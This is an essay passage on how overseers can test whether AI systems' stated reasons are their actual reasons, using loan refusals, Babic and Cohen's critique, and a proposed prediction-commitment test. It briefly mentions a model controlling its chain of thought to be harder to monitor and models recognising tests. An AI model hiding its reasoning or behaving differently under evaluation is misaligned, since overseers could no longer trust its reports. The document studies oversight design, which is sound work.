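This argument holds only if it is hard to write good reasons for a bad decision. Dover's council never published adequate reasons for approving 521 homes, but a language model could have written several pages of them in a minute, with a paragraph on every objection. The council could then have asked for ten versions and published the best. If acceptable reasons take almost no effort to write, a court or an overseer can learn very little from a decision-maker having produced them.

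The reasons a model gives also do not constrain its later decisions unless someone has designed the model so that they do. But the law can hold the lender to those reasons, and the lender has money and a reputation to lose.

The fact that reasons are easy to produce can also help the overseer, who can demand a recorded reason for every decision and use software to compare them all. Foster's lawyers needed decades to show that Lanier had applied his reasons only to Black jurors. A lender that kept good records could look for similar inconsistencies in a year's refusals overnight. Easily produced reasons are therefore a much bigger problem for someone who reads them one at a time than for someone who can test them against thousands of other decisions.

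### Acceptable reasons are not enough for an overseer

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a bank whose algorithm refuses a loan can give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if that reason didn't cause the refusal. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, reply with a story about two navy pilots, in which Goose flies behind Maverick and has to know when Maverick will slow down, or they may crash.

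Suppose Maverick slows down because of thick cloud, but says he did it because the gap between the planes had grown too large. Either would be a good reason. But the next time they meet thick cloud, Maverick will slow down and Goose, not expecting it, will keep his speed. Goose has to act on a prediction of what Maverick will do, so only the actual reason helps him.

An overseer who approves actions beforehand is in Goose's position. Ana's situation is partly different, since a legitimate reason might convince her that the refusal was fair. But if she wants to change something and reapply, she needs the actual reason as much as Goose does.

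Babic and Cohen acknowledge that the law often accepts stated reasons that may not be the real ones, because judges can't always know their own motives. They think we can hold algorithms to a higher standard. In an interpretable model, which is simple enough for an ordinary person to follow, the calculation supplies the actual reasons. They are much more skeptical of approximations such as LIME, whose explanations they call "fool's gold".

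They are right about Ana's scorecard. Their solution helps less with an agent that reads documents and writes emails, because nobody has a points table that can do that job. Nor can the manager rely instead on reading the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought and that this reasoning had become drastically harder to monitor. The manager still needs the agent's actual reasons, but she has to infer them partly from its behavior.

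### Whether tested reliability is enough

Perhaps overseers should worry less about explanations and test whether the system works. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes an earlier article in which Babic, Cohen and two colleagues argued that regulators of medical AI should focus on safety and effectiveness. They favored well-designed clinical trials over explanations of opaque models.

Buijsman describes several versions of this view. Alex London argues that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that patients will suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. Maya Krishnan adds that you can find discrimination by looking at the pattern of results, without explaining any single result.

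This is a strong argument when someone can measure the results. A hospital can compare an AI's reading of a scan with a later biopsy, and a patient with cancer would presumably prefer the system that finds it. The argument is weaker for lending. The lender never learns whether Ana would have repaid a loan it refused her, so it may not discover that the refusal was a mistake.

In their 2023 article, Babic and Cohen recommend an interpretable model by default, unless there is evidence that an opaque one would suit the task better, so even they do not always put reliability first. They also deny that simple models are always less accurate, citing a three-rule model that predicted reoffending in a Florida county as accurately as COMPAS, a well-known commercial system.

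They would sometimes accept lower accuracy for the sake of procedural justice, which concerns whether people get a fair process as well as a good result. In their example, an algorithm denies a patient an organ transplant, and she wants to know whether it used her age, smoking, income or religion. Knowing how accurate the system is would not answer her question. Buijsman draws on Kate Vredenburgh's similar argument that people need explanations to protect their interests, both in planning what to do and in trying to correct mistakes.

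A patient who dies because the hospital chose a less accurate system would have a much stronger complaint than one who never got an explanation. So the procedural argument can't justify a large loss of accuracy in medicine. It is more persuasive when the loss is small, or when the people affected disagree about what the system's goals should be, as they may about who deserves an organ transplant.

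Buijsman also replies that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the people who use it, which should worry even someone who cares only about results. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) found the opposite problem when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. An AI that was 86% accurate did not improve their results, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it.

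He proposes giving the AI a different job, and describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays straightforward claims and sends the rest to an employee, who decides without seeing any AI recommendation. A person therefore makes every rejection and can give the actual reasons for it. Ana's lender could handle refusals the same way. This works less well if the dangerous mistakes are approvals, such as a loan to a fraudster, because people check automatic approvals only occasionally.

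Like prediction tests, reliability tests miss rare failures, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. They can still be a useful minimum. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Replacing that evaluation with a well-written explanation of why the model was safe would not make anyone inside or outside the company safer.

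### Letting courts develop the standard

Deeks (2019) argues in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that judges should work out case by case what AI explanations must contain, as they have developed much of the common law. They would have to decide who an explanation is for, how complex it can be, how long a reader should need to understand it, and what to do about trade secrets.

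The explanation a court wants would depend on the case. If an agency used AI to help write a regulation, a court might want an account of the whole model and its error rate. If the agency used it to decide someone's disability claim, the court might want an explanation of that decision. A judge who uses an algorithm's forecast in criminal sentencing has her own reasons to ask how it works. Deeks expects agencies to prepare better explanations once they know judges will demand them.

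She concedes that this approach would at first be less predictable than a statute, but judges could take account of new technology without waiting for a legislature. English law on giving reasons for planning decisions developed in much this way and has lasted well.

Courts are less well placed to set standards for approving actions beforehand. They normally see a dispute after something has gone wrong and someone has sued, whereas a credit manager may have to approve a hundred actions in a morning. Judges also have a poor record with evidence about what people understand, as James Free's case shows. But Deeks suggests a better tool for courts, which is to change the facts and run the algorithm again. A court could test whether the stated reasons predict what the system does by checking whether a defendant would still be rated high-risk if he were ten years older or had one fewer arrest.

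### A proposal for a combined test

A rule could combine the two standards by requiring reasons that people can use to make checkable predictions. This is a proposal, not a description of an existing rule.

When the system made a decision, it would record its reasons and a few commitments about how it would decide other cases. For a refusal, these would include what would have changed the result and which facts made no difference. Someone independent of the developer, such as a regulator or the applicant's expert, would then choose the test cases. The developer could not see the cases in advance or change the commitments afterward.

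The tester should include cases that vary facts missing from the stated reasons, particularly where she suspects another explanation. Suppose Ben's lender had to make commitments in its false letter. Ben has 63 points, the real pass mark is 60, and the lender secretly takes ten points off anyone from his neighborhood.

| Lender's commitment | Case the tester chooses | Result | Did the lender keep it? |
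|---|---|---|---|
| Seven more points would be enough | Ben with 70 points | Accept | Yes |
| Everyone needs 70 points | Someone from across town with 63 points | Accept | No |
| Neighborhood makes no difference | Ben with an address across town | Accept | No |

If the lender could choose, it would publish the first row. The other two rows show that the letter is false, and the tester can discover this without understanding the lender's software.

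For an agent, the commitments should mostly concern results and limits. The agent might commit not to pay out a loan without approval and to ask for help when two documents conflict. The tester would also give the agent's reasons to people who do the manager's job, to see whether the reasons help them predict its actions and catch planted errors. If the agent broke a commitment, the lender would have to fix the problem and, until then, send decisions of that kind to a person.

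A developer might respond by making the commitments too vague to break, such as "We consider all relevant circumstances." The tester should therefore count how many of her cases the commitments settle, as well as how many of those the system gets right. A regulator could then reject reasons that settle too few cases.

A system could also commit to a terrible rule and follow it perfectly. The lender that refuses everyone from three districts would easily pass a prediction test. A judge or regulator would still have to decide whether the lender's reasons were lawful, however accurate the predictions were.

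The agent's ability to recognize tests is a harder problem. The tester could use cases from the agent's past work instead of writing new ones, since the agent could not have recognized a test that didn't exist yet. But she could no longer change just one fact in a case. She would have to search the files for two real applicants who were similar except for that fact, much as Foster's lawyers compared the prospective jurors Eddie Hood and Billy Graves. If the failure was of a rare kind, she might not find a second applicant.
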